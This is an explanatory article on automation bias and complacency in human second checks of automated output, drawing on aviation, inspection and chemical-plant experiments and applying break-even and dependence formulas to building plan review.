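# Automation bias in second checks: what happens to human scrutiny after an AI marks something as compliant

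## What a second check adds, and how to tell whether it has weakened

Before a city issues a permit for a new building, a plan reviewer in its building department checks the drawings against the building and zoning codes and lists what the applicant has to correct. In some departments, software now checks the drawings first, though the reviewer still has to approve them. A reviewer may open the drawings for a pair of townhouses and find the stair, the smoke alarms and the fire separation (the wall that has to hold back a fire between the homes) already marked compliant.

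The reviewer may now measure the stair less carefully, or not at all. The city may still catch more faults than when the reviewer worked alone, because the software finds some the reviewer would have missed. Both can be true, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

The first pass is the software's check, and the second check is the human review of the same item. A false pass is a faulty item that the software passes, such as a stair marked compliant although its steps are too high. (Doctors call this a false negative.) The catch rate is the share of false passes that the second check finds.

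### Automation bias and the pass mark

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, repeats the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads to two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an omission error when they miss the high steps because the software did not flag them. They make a commission error when they order the applicant to add a smoke alarm because the software reported it missing, even though the drawings already show it.

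Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means checking an automated system less often or less closely because it has been reliable. A reviewer who has seen the AI mark stairs correctly two hundred times and no longer opens the stair detail is complacent, even if no single mark led them to stop. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, treats the two as overlapping and attention as central to both. It reports that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, affects experts as well as novices, and is not removed by simple practice. It also reports that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

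A pass mark makes omission errors in particular more likely because it doesn't direct the reviewer to any part of the drawing. When the AI flags a stair by mistake, the reviewer looks at it and has a fair chance of seeing the error. If the reviewer misses it, the applicant who has to redraw the stair has every reason to object. But when the AI passes a faulty stair, nobody looks at it, and the applicant has no reason to complain.

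The limited evidence fits this account. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* cites a finding that the bias is strongest when a machine advises a clinician that a case is normal. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns of prescribing errors, participants made 13.5% more omission errors than commission errors when the software was wrong. The difference was statistically significant in only one of the three conditions, a simple task with interruptions.

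### Responding to a warning and relying on its absence

Joachim Meyer, a researcher on warning systems, described the difference between flags and passes in more general terms. In an early experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator, and the results pointed to two separate dimensions of trust. Meyer (2004) then built an analysis around them in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance is what a person does in response to a warning, and reliance is what a person leaves undone because no warning has come. This sense of compliance is different from the one used in a building department, where the word means that a design meets the code. A driver who stops when the oil light comes on is complying, while one who never checks the oil because the light is off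 is relying. Trusting a pass mark is also reliance, because the mark amounts to the absence of a warning.

How far a reviewer can trust the software's flags depends on what share of them point to real faults, and how far they can trust its passes depends on what share of the passed items are sound. In an invented example, a reviewer handles 1,000 items, 50 of which contain a fault. The software flags 35 of the 50, and it also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 sound items. Only 27% of its 130 flags are genuine, but 855 of its 870 passes, just over 98%, are sound. The tool misses three faults in ten, yet a reviewer who spot-checks its passes will find them right almost every time, simply because faults are rare.

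In practice, trust in flags and trust in silence are not fully separate. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students steered a drifting target with a joystick while watching a deliberately awkward gauge for failures. Some had no aid. Others had a perfect alarm, one that gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials, or one that missed 32 of 40 failures, and the students knew which way an imperfect alarm would err. The false alarms damaged both kinds of trust. Although the alarm that gave them never missed a failure, students using it steered worse than those with the perfect alarm even while it was silent, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge.

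Unlike a complacent plan reviewer, the students whose alarm missed failures caught about 95% of those failures themselves. But they knew the alarm was bad, and it gave them constant practice. Careful checking is harder to maintain in plan review when the tool is good, because its false passes are so rare that a reviewer may go weeks without seeing one.

### What two checkers find together

A second check can catch faults that the first one missed. If one inspector finds 70% of faults, a second inspector of equal skill, working independently, should find 70% of the remaining 30%, so together they find 91%. A third would raise the figure to 97.3%. Cymek (2024) sets out this calculation in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* and adds that people who check the same work are rarely independent in practice. Because they know that someone else is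 checking too, some of them make less effort, which psychologists call social loafing.

Nuclear engineers have a formula for lost independence. It belongs to the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP, a method from a 1983 handbook for estimating how often operators make mistakes. Let *k* be the chance that a person fails at a task taken by itself, and let *a* be the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. After a failure at the preceding task, the chance of failing at this one is

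*a* + (1 − *a*)*k*.

The handbook fixes five levels of *a*. With the inspectors above, *k* is 0.30, and the pair does as follows.

| Dependence | *a* | Second inspector misses a fault the first missed | Pair finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 30% | 91% |
| Low | 1/20 | 33.5% | 90% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 40% | 88% |
| High | 1/2 | 65% | 80.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 70% |

At the bottom of the table, the second inspector adds cost but no benefit. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the numbers. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) point out that the five levels had no documented basis, that the handbook included a call for better ones, and that analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Their own estimates, from students operating a simulated nuclear plant, range from about 20% to 100%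 for eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on only one or two joint failures among 12 to 16 students, too few to be conclusive.

### The break-even rule

When software makes the first pass, the two checkers no longer have equal skill, and the sum needs a more general form. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, supplied one for radiologists who read breast X-rays with computer prompts:

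P(human fails) = P(human fails, given that the machine succeeds) × P(machine succeeds) + P(human fails, given that the machine fails) × P(machine fails).

The human has the last word, so a human failure is a failure of the whole arrangement. For plan review, let *t* be the share of faults that the software finds, *c* the catch rate, and *h* the share that a reviewer would find with no software at all. Assume for now that the reviewer acts on every fault the software flags. Then the first product is zero. What slips through is the share that the software misses and the reviewer misses as well, (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*), and the pair finds the rest:

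1 − (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*) = *t* + (1 − *t*)*c*.

The pair beats the reviewer working alone when this exceeds *h*. Solving for *c* gives the break-even rule:

*c* > (*h* − *t*) / (1 − *t*).

Suppose a reviewer working alone would find 85 of 100 faults, and software finds 70, leaving 30. (The 70 is illustrative and doesn't describe an actual plan-checking product.) The rule gives (0.85 − 0.70) / 0.30 = 0.50, so the reviewer has to catch more than 15 of the remaining 30 for the pair to find more faults than the reviewer would alone. At a catch rate of 0.85, the pair would find 95 or 96 faults. At 0.30, it would find 79, and the city would be better off without the software, since the reviewer alone would find 85.

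The threshold falls as the software improves. If the software found 80 faults, a catch rate above 0.25 would be enough, and once *t* exceeds *h* the pair does better even if the reviewer never looks. But more reliable software may also make reviewers complacent, which would lower their actual catch rate. Whether the threshold or the actual rate falls faster is an empirical question.

Even an attentive reviewer may catch fewer than 85% of the faults the software leaves, because those 30 may be the hard ones. Strigini and his co-authors express this with a covariance. When human and machine examine a case separately, the chance that both miss something is the product of their separate chances of missing it, plus a covariance term that is positive when they tend to fail on the same cases. In the example, the reviewer alone misses 15 faults. If all 15 are among the 30 that the software also misses,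 a fully attentive reviewer catches exactly half of the 30. This is the break-even point, where the software adds nothing and any drop in attention makes the pair worse than the reviewer alone. If the software instead finds all 15, a fully attentive reviewer catches the other 30 and nothing gets through, so a tool's overall score understates its value when it finds the faults people miss.

The THERP formula can be used to model a loss of attention. If the software's misses are no harder to catch than other faults, the reviewer's catch rate on them is (1 − *a*)*h*. In the example, this rate stays above 0.50 as long as *a* is below about 0.41. The pair catches about 92% of faults with moderate dependence and just under 83% with high dependence, which is slightly worse than the reviewer alone.

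The rule assumes that the reviewer acts on every flagged fault and that all faults matter equally. A reviewer tired of false flags may start dismissing genuine ones too, and if 5% of those are dismissed, the catch rate in the example has to exceed 0.62 instead of 0.50. Plan reviewers also don't consider all faults equal. The formula counts a missing fire separation and a missing dimension as one fault each, so a department could miss fewer faults overall and still be less safe. Doing the calculation separately for faults that can kill people addresses this problem. The formula also leaves out false flags and staff time.

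### Effort, catch rate and combined result

Studies of second checks measure three things. Effort is how much work the checker does, measured by seconds per image, area searched or documents opened, for example. The catch rate is the share of the problems missed by the first check that the second checker finds. The combined result is the total that both checks find, which is what the public cares about. Many studies report only one of these measures, and readers then mistake it for the others.

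Cymek's experiments measured both how hard people searched and how much they found, alone and in pairs. Participants searched 320 grainy images, made to resemble mammograms, for a letter E among decoy Fs. They uncovered each image bit by bit with the mouse, which let the computer record where they looked and for how long. One experiment used a blind check, in which the second inspector works without having seen the first result. No one reduced their effort, and pairs found 71% of the targets, while people working alone found 40%.

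In the other experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from a partner. A script placed the marks, correctly for the first 240 images and then not at all for the last 80, which left nine targets unmarked. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on an image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference from first inspectors was statistically significant. Second inspectors found an average of 3.05 of the nine unmarked targets, not reliably different from the 3.21 that solo inspectors found. Pairs found 6.06, far more than one person did. The second check had therefore weakened relative to the first inspection in time spent, but it had held up against solo work in targets found.

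These results call for some caution because each group had about 20 people, so a modest fall in the catch rate could have gone undetected. The pair scores also combine the findings of people who never saw each other's marks, and the partner was presented as human, not as an AI. Cymek also describes earlier experiments with less reassuring results. In a simulated chemical plant, where participants handled three tasks at once, second checkers who saw a reliable partner's ratings checked substantially less and found fewer defects, though the pairs still found more than people working alone. In another study, two people monitored the same automated process at the same time, and both reduced their checking so much that together they checked no significantly larger share of its decisions than one person did.

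Less effort may do a lot of harm, a little or none. Some effort is wasted anyway. Cymek's solo inspectors uncovered almost 89% of the image area and still missed most of the targets, so how much an inspector looks at is a poor measure of how much they notice. A reviewer may also spend the minutes saved on the stair checking sheets that the software cannot read, and find other faults there. Even if the catch rate falls, the combined result is still ahead as long as the rate stays above break-even. But a reviewer can also open every sheet, spend the usual time and catch less.

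The catch rate is the most informative of the three measures and the hardest to observe. In ordinary work nobody knows how many false passes there were, because faults that both checks missed go unrecorded. One way to estimate the catch rate is to plant known faults in the work and count how many the checkers find. A low score may mean that the faults are hard to find or that the checkers have become less careful. To tell which, a department can give the same drawings to reviewers who have not seen the software's marks. The difference between their catch rate and the usual checkers' rate shows how much the second check has weakened.

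An average can also hide harm to some decisions. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed data from 50 professionals who read 180 mammograms with and without computer support. They warn that such aids can make some decisions worse and that common methods of assessment may miss this.

### How far the bias varies

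The reviewer's unaided performance, the *h* in the break-even rule, can also change over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of research on general-purpose AI, cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. A drop of that size would lower *h* in the example from 0.85 to about 0.80 and the break-even catch rate from 0.50 to about 0.33. A pair with a catch rate of 0.40 would then look better than the reviewer alone, but would still find fewer faults than the same reviewer did before the software was installed. It is therefore best to measure *h* before installation.

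The survey finds that evidence on automation bias in tasks done with generative AI has accumulated over the past year. It rightly gives no single figure for the size of the effect, because the bias's size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and the checker's accountability for the outcome. A catch rate from radiology therefore does not necessarily apply to plan review. There is little evidence on how years of working with such tools affect people.

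In one large experiment in the survey, 2,784 participants did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable view of AI. Overruling a pass mark in plan review also takes extra effort. A reviewer can accept the mark by doing nothing, but to overrule it they have to open the detail, take the measurement, find the code section and write the correction. If the result carries over from annotation to drawings, a department could raise its catch rate just by making pass marks easier to overrule in the interface.

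## Flight simulators: pilots and students who stopped cross-checking

Automation bias became a subject of research through experiments in flight simulators. By the 1990s, an airliner's computers could follow a planned route, receive new instructions from air traffic control and report a failing engine, so pilots did less and monitored more. Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago wanted to know whether people monitoring such systems still checked the computer's output against the other instruments.

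### Airline pilots and a false engine fire

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes an experiment with 25 airline pilots who were used to "glass" cockpits, where screens have replaced most of the dials. The pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The automation got some routine changes wrong, for instance to the altitude, heading or radio frequency, and no warning appeared. The pilots missed about 55% of these failures, although other displays showed them. No group flew without the automation, so we can't tell how many a pilot would have missed anyway.

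The engine fire, by contrast, was a false warning. The experimenters programmed the aircraft's engine indication and crew alerting system (EICAS), which displays engine readings and warning messages, to report a fire in a healthy engine. Before the flight, they had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that an EICAS message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

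Some of the pilots apparently believed they had seen other signs of fire. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this a "phantom memory". In the 1998 experiment and a later one with two-person crews, pilots justified the shutdown by recalling several confirming indicators that had not been present. Mosier thinks experience may contribute, because experienced pilots know what a fire looks like on the instruments and fill in the missing signs.

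The false memories may matter more than the shutdowns to anyone who runs a second check. A pilot's sincere memory of checking isn't reliable evidence that the check took place. If plan reviewers are like these pilots, a department can't establish that they looked at the stair detail by asking them, and would need a record of which sheets they opened.

### Students with and without an aid

A year later, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) made the missing comparison in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, an experiment with 80 students. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the method in full. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, while also pressing a button whenever one of four gauges entered its red zone and another whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students worked unaided, and the other half had a monitoring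 aid that displayed a message when one of these events occurred and told them which button to press.

The experimenters told the second group that the aid was good but fallible, and that the gauges and the map were always right. The eight trials, each a little over eight minutes long, included 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly. It stayed silent at six, the equivalent of false passes, and at the other six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted.

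| Events | Number | Right with the aid | Right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gives the correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid stays silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gives a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

These are averages per student. (The 6.0 is what remains after subtracting the other two rows from the unaided group's total, and it makes sense, since nobody can follow a wrong instruction that never appears.)

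Students with the aid missed 41% of the silent events, compared with 3% for students without it. In the terms used for plan review, the catch rate was 59% instead of 97%. The THERP formula for dependence between checkers would put *a* at about 0.39, between its moderate and high levels. This loss is much clearer than the one Cymek found among people searching grainy images for a letter. The comparison between the two groups of students is also clean, because they faced the same events and only one group had the aid.

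The aid still helped overall. With it, the students got about eleven events right that they would otherwise have got wrong. They lost a little over two when it gave no prompt and almost four when it gave bad instructions, for a net gain of five. Aviation Today reported the error rates on the twelve trick events and concluded that faith in the computer could put pilots on a "slippery slope", but it left out the total, which was better with the computer.

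The break-even rule explains why the total held up. Leaving aside the six wrong instructions, there were 94 real events, of which the aid announced 88, or 94%. Unaided students responded to about 83% of the 94. Software that finds more than a person does can afford a careless second check, and here the pair reached 92%. Had the students ignored all six silent events, they would still have managed about 88%. (The scoring flatters both groups slightly, because on the silent events any button press counted as noticing, even the wrong one.)

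The students underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. Those who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both omission (correlation 0.44) and commission (0.66). People can apparently think a tool is less reliable than it is and still leave the monitoring to it.

### A second crew member

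Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch what the other misses. To test whether a second person protects against automation bias, Skitka ran the same simulation with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The simulation again included six silent events and six wrong instructions.

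Having a second person present made no measurable difference to either kind of error. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six silent events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. In a companion experiment at NASA Ames, two-person crews of professional pilots made the same kinds of error. That experiment had no pilots flying alone, so only the student study compares one person with two.

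Cymek notes that two aviation studies that found no advantage for teams suggested that each person relied on the other as well as on the aid, but this was speculation. In the student crews, the arithmetic is an alternative explanation, because a co-pilot who is multiplying two-digit numbers is not looking at the gauges.

The same experiment tested two ways of prompting people to check. One was to display the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid, which half the participants saw and which had no effect. The other was training. Some participants learned only that they could verify the aid's instructions, some learned that they must, and some also learned about omission and commission errors and why people make them. The last group followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for those told only that they could verify. Telling participants that they must verify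 did not reliably help.

None of the training reduced the number of events that people missed when the automation gave no alert. This is discouraging for plan review, because a pass mark, like the absence of an alert, does nothing to remind reviewers of their training.

### Failing to look, or looking and preferring the computer

People who followed an instruction that reliable gauges contradicted may never have looked at the gauges, or they may have looked and believed the computer instead. In the first case they need a reason or a reminder to look, and in the second they need a better sense of which source to trust.

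Skitka asked 70 students to imagine flying a twin-engined aircraft after a loud bang and a smell of smoke. The computer reported that the first engine was on fire, while the gauges showed that engine running normally and the second one failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport. With a choice for the computer scored as +1 and a choice for the gauges as −1, the average was 0.01. Students mostly went with whichever source was more reliable, and they showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable.

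So the bias largely disappeared once people had both readings and knew how far to trust each. Skitka infers that people in the simulator had failed to look at the other reading. A written scenario removes what makes checking hard in a cockpit, which is having to find the other reading while doing something else. But if the inference is right, showing the stair dimensions beside the pass mark should help more than another warning that the software makes mistakes.

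### Constant and varying reliability

In a separate line of experiments, researchers studied what makes people stop looking in the first place. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer with a joystick and manage fuel while an automated system monitored the engines for malfunctions and corrected them. The volunteers had to step in when the automation missed one. There were 16 malfunctions in every ten minutes. The automation always caught 14 of them for some people, always caught nine for others, and alternated between 14 and nine for the rest.

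People caught about 82% of the malfunctions the automation missed when its reliability varied, but about 33% when its reliability stayed constant. In another version of the experiment, where people only had to watch the engines, both groups detected failures well and the difference disappeared.

This suggests that how much people relax depends on how steady a tool is as well as how good it is, perhaps because users can't settle into a routine with a tool that keeps changing. The exact percentages may not hold outside that laboratory, where failures came every few minutes.

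### Whether checking less is a mistake

An objection applies to all of this work, and Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki put it most fully in *Attention and complacency* (2000). Attention is limited, so a person with several things to watch ought to look less often at the one that seldom goes wrong. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures because they were rightly looking elsewhere, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to work out how much checking the situation warranted and show that the person did less. Moray and Inagaki also disliked the word itself. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they wrote that calling behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

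Skitka's simulation shows how strong the objection is. A gauge that entered the red zone returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded. To be sure of catching every such event without the aid, a student had to look at least every ten seconds, or about 400 times over the eight trials. The aid failed to report only four gauge events, so the student would have needed about 100 looks for each one. Someone who looked every 20 seconds would catch roughly half of them, and it is hard to call that person careless if the joystick needed the rest of their attention.

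The standard can be written down. Let *p* be the chance that the software is wrong about an item, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the cost of missing it and *C* the cost of checking. The check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose that a missed error leads to 100 minutes of redrawing and a check finds four errors in five. If the software is wrong about one item in 50, a check is worth up to 1.6 minutes. If it is wrong about one in 500, a check is worth about ten seconds, and a reviewer who cuts back is right to do so. For a missing fire separation, though, the loss *L* is a possible death, and a careful check may still be well worth the time after the same tenfold improvement in the software.

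There are some reasons to doubt that the students cut back on checking sensibly. If they had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have steered better than the unaided group, but Skitka found no significant difference, and the students did not find the session any easier. They also believed that the aid missed almost one event in five, which is more than it did and would have justified more checking than the true rate. This evidence is not decisive, because the students gave their estimate after the session and a study of this size could have missed a modest gain in steering.

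*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* addresses the objection by calculating the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In that model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that the model penalised more heavily. This supports the charge of complacency, but the result depends on the penalties the model assigns, which are a matter of judgement.

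Accident investigators rarely have such a standard. In January 2021 a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737-500, flight 182, crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 62 people aboard. According to the final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee (2022), the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, pulled back the left thrust lever while the right one stayed where it was. The imbalance eventually rolled the aircraft to the left, and the pilots did not notice it in time. The contributing factors named by the committee included a protective system that disengaged the autothrottle too late, as well as complacency about automation and confirmation bias, which it said might have reduced the crew's monitoring. The accident doesn't show whether crews on uneventful flights check the levers any more often.

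### The attention account

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey tried to combine these lines of research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. On their account, a reliable system draws a person's attention away from the raw information behind it. Usually nothing goes wrong, so checking that information seems unnecessary and the person checks it less the next time. A failure can reverse this process, but only if the person notices it.

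This explains why Parasuraman's volunteers did badly only when they had other tasks, and why varying the automation's reliability helped, since it kept giving them failures to notice. It also accounts for people who look at the right reading but don't take it in.

This account of why attention moves only partly answers Moray and Inagaki, because it doesn't establish how much attention should have stayed. Parasuraman and Manzey accept Moray and Inagaki's main point, and their definition of complacency requires monitoring below some standard, with a visible effect on performance. They turn to experiments in which that standard is easier to set, such as those where people diagnose a fault in a simulated plant. Researchers can list the readings a person needs to verify the computer's diagnosis and count how many the person opened. People who looked at the information without taking it in are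 a harder case for the objectors, because they spent time on the check and gained nothing from it.

Plan review resembles the diagnosis task more than the cockpit. A drawing stays the same while a reviewer checks it, whereas a cockpit anomaly can return to normal after ten seconds. A department can also list the measurements a reviewer needs to confirm that a stair the AI passed is compliant, and then decide which are worth the time.

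### Which kind of accountability helped

If people check less because nothing seems to depend on it, holding them accountable for the result might help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* by varying what students were accountable for. Students accountable for overall performance or decision accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for response time or steering did not reduce these errors.

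Among professional pilots in the 1998 experiment, accountability imposed by the experimenters made no significant difference, perhaps because airline pilots already feel so responsible for their passengers that an experimenter can't add much. But Mosier recounts that pilots who said they felt accountable for how they dealt with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) had reported the same pattern among both students and commercial pilots in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. This is a correlation, and conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

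The student result is more useful to a building department, because a department can choose what it holds reviewers accountable for. Many permit offices track how quickly applications move, but holding students accountable for speed did not make them check the automation more carefully.

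## Circuit boards inspected after a robot

Skitka's students had a reason to look away from the gauges, because they also had to steer with a joystick. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) removed that reason by giving people only one task, checking circuit boards for defects. They compared people who worked alone with people who inspected boards after a robot had checked them.

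### Five defects the robot missed

The analysis included 42 students, who each searched the same 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. They uncovered each image with the mouse, as in Cymek's search for a letter E in grainy images, while the computer recorded how much they uncovered and how long they took.

One group worked alone, and the other checked boards that a robot arm called Panda appeared to have inspected first. Students in the second group watched the arm move a webcam from board to board, and later heard it working behind a partition. Red marks on their screens showed the defects it had supposedly found, and they had to add any it had missed and remove any wrong marks. The experimenters had actually scripted the marks. Panda also ran while the first group worked, supposedly inspecting other boards, so both groups had a robot in the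 room.

The images came in four blocks of 80, each with 24 defects. Panda marked every defect in the first three blocks but only 19 in the fourth, which left five for the students to find. On average, students working alone found 4.23 of those five (85%), and students following the robot found 3.30 (66%). The THERP formula gives a dependence *a* of about 0.22, lower than the 0.39 for Skitka's students.

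The statistical evidence is not strong. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which checks only for worse performance in the robot group. That choice is defensible because the researchers had predicted worse performance, but a two-sided test would have given about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

### Looking without attending

The students who worked after the robot don't seem to have looked any less. Both groups uncovered an average of between 87.5% and 92% of the board throughout. Their time per image fell from about 19 seconds in the first block to about 11 in the last two. Neither measure differed significantly between the groups, nor did their questionnaire answers. Students in both groups said they had put in a lot of effort, done a very good job and felt responsible for the task.

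Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what it uncovered. They cite an earlier experiment with an assistance system, in which people opened the information that revealed an error but missed the error, and afterwards had no idea what the information had been. They also cite Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), who found that most pilots scanned the display showing the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

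People also miss defects when no robot is involved. *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog* reports that observers miss 20–40% of plainly visible items they know they are looking for. The students who worked alone missed about 20% of the defects on their boards. The robot may only have worsened a tendency people already have.

A building department's record of which sheets a reviewer opened has the same limit. It can show that a reviewer never opened the stair detail, but not whether a reviewer who did open it took in the height of the steps. The students' logs would have made the two groups look equally diligent, although one missed an average of 1.7 of the five defects and the other missed 0.8.

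Besides inattention, another possible explanation is that a student noticed a faint scratch but decided it didn't count because the robot hadn't marked it. Results from Cymek's letter search weakly support this. Second inspectors who saw a partner's marks made only 0.42 false marks each over the whole session, compared with 1.58 for people working alone and 3.84 for first inspectors. Seeing the partner's marks had apparently made them more reluctant to add any.

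*Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes several such failures that look alike to an observer. The difference would matter in plan review because the remedies differ. A reviewer who never took in the step height needs something that makes them read it, whereas one who read it but deferred to the software needs a reason to trust their own reading.

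Another possible explanation is the low-prevalence effect, in which people searching for something rare are more likely to miss it when it appears. By the last block, the students working alone had been finding roughly one defect a minute for about an hour, while those following the robot had not seen a single unmarked defect in that time. They might have missed just as many if the marks had come from a person or had no stated source.

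### What the robot and the students found together

Students working alone found about 77 of the 96 defects, or 80%. The robot marked 91, and the students who checked after it found an average of 3.3 of the other five. If they kept all 91 correct marks, the total was 94.3, or 98%. They would have had to delete about 17 of those marks to do no better than the students working alone.

The robot found 95% of the defects and a student working alone found 80%. By the break-even rule, the robot and student together would therefore have found more than a student alone even if the student had found nothing. If the students following the robot had been as attentive as the solo group, the total would have been 95.2 defects. Because they were less attentive, they missed about one more defect out of 96.

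The experimenters chose the robot's accuracy, though, and a real tool may be much worse. If students still caught 66% of the defects the robot missed, a student and the robot together would beat a student alone as long as the robot found more than about 42% of all defects. People would probably check such a poor robot's work more carefully, which would lower that threshold further.

The students spent about 75 minutes on the boards and added those 3.3 defects to the robot's 91. That may not be worth the time if the defects are only scratches.

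### Social loafing

Automation bias would mean the students missed defects because they trusted a machine. Cymek and colleagues tested for social loafing, which doesn't require a machine. People clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when others do it with them. They loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their partner is good at the task, and when their work duplicates their partner's. A second checker is often in all three situations.

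Much of the evidence comes from a simulated chemical plant. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) had 36 people order supplies by mental arithmetic, change coolant by opening and closing valves, and monitor an automated process. To verify any of the automation's 144 decisions, a participant had to open two readings. Some participants believed they alone were responsible for the monitoring, while others believed they shared it with the person at the next workstation and that only the pair's result would count.

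People working alone fully checked 112 decisions on average, and people who thought they had a partner checked 85. Together, two partners covered 125, not significantly more than one person working alone. If each had kept the solo rate and chosen independently which decisions to check, they would have covered about 137. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) had already reported a similar drop in checking.

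All of these people were monitoring automation, so automation bias may explain why they skipped some checks, but not why those with a partner skipped more. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) gives better evidence that motivation was involved. People who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. But when those sharing the work expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the pairs did better than one person. The workload was the same with or without expected feedback, so competition for attention can't explain the difference.

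Loafing explains the circuit board results less well, because the students who inspected after the robot showed no measurable drop in effort. Cymek and colleagues suppose that the drop was in mental effort. This may be right, but nobody can test it from mouse movements, and they suggest that future studies record brain activity.

People may also feel more responsible beside a machine than beside a colleague, which might make them loaf less. In the first study of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants rated their own responsibility after a moral failure by their team. The average rating was 47.8 when the teammate was an AI and 40.8 when it was a human. But the students following Panda also said they felt responsible, and they still missed more defects.

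### Whether the second checker sees the first result

The partners in the chemical-plant study monitored the process at the same time, whereas a plan reviewer works after the software has finished. A department can therefore choose whether to show the reviewer the software's marks. Cymek's letter search tested both options with human partners, and second inspectors spent less time than first inspectors only when they could see the first inspectors' marks.

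Part of that gap may have come from the first inspectors, who took longer than solo inspectors (a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance), perhaps because they knew someone would see their marks. When the marks disappeared in the last block, the second inspectors uncovered as much of the images as before, or slightly more. Eighty images without a mark are easier to notice than the five gaps among 19 correct marks that the students following the robot faced.

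Cymek and Manzey (2022) had made the same comparison in the chemical plant, where one person rated the quality of the chemicals after another person had.

| Experiment | Other tasks at the same time | Second checker sees the first result | Second checker compared with a person alone | Pair compared with a person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter search | No | No | No less effort | Found more |
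| Letter search | No | Yes | No significant difference in effort or targets found | Found more |
| Chemical plant | Yes | No | No less effort | Found more |
| Chemical plant | Yes | Yes | Much less checking, fewer defects found | Found more |
| Circuit boards | No | Yes | Same measured effort, fewer defects found | Found more, by the sum above |

Moray and Inagaki would ask whether the people in the fourth row had a better use for their attention. Apparently they didn't use it elsewhere, because they put no extra effort into the parallel task that was theirs alone. This makes it harder to defend checking less as a sensible use of attention.

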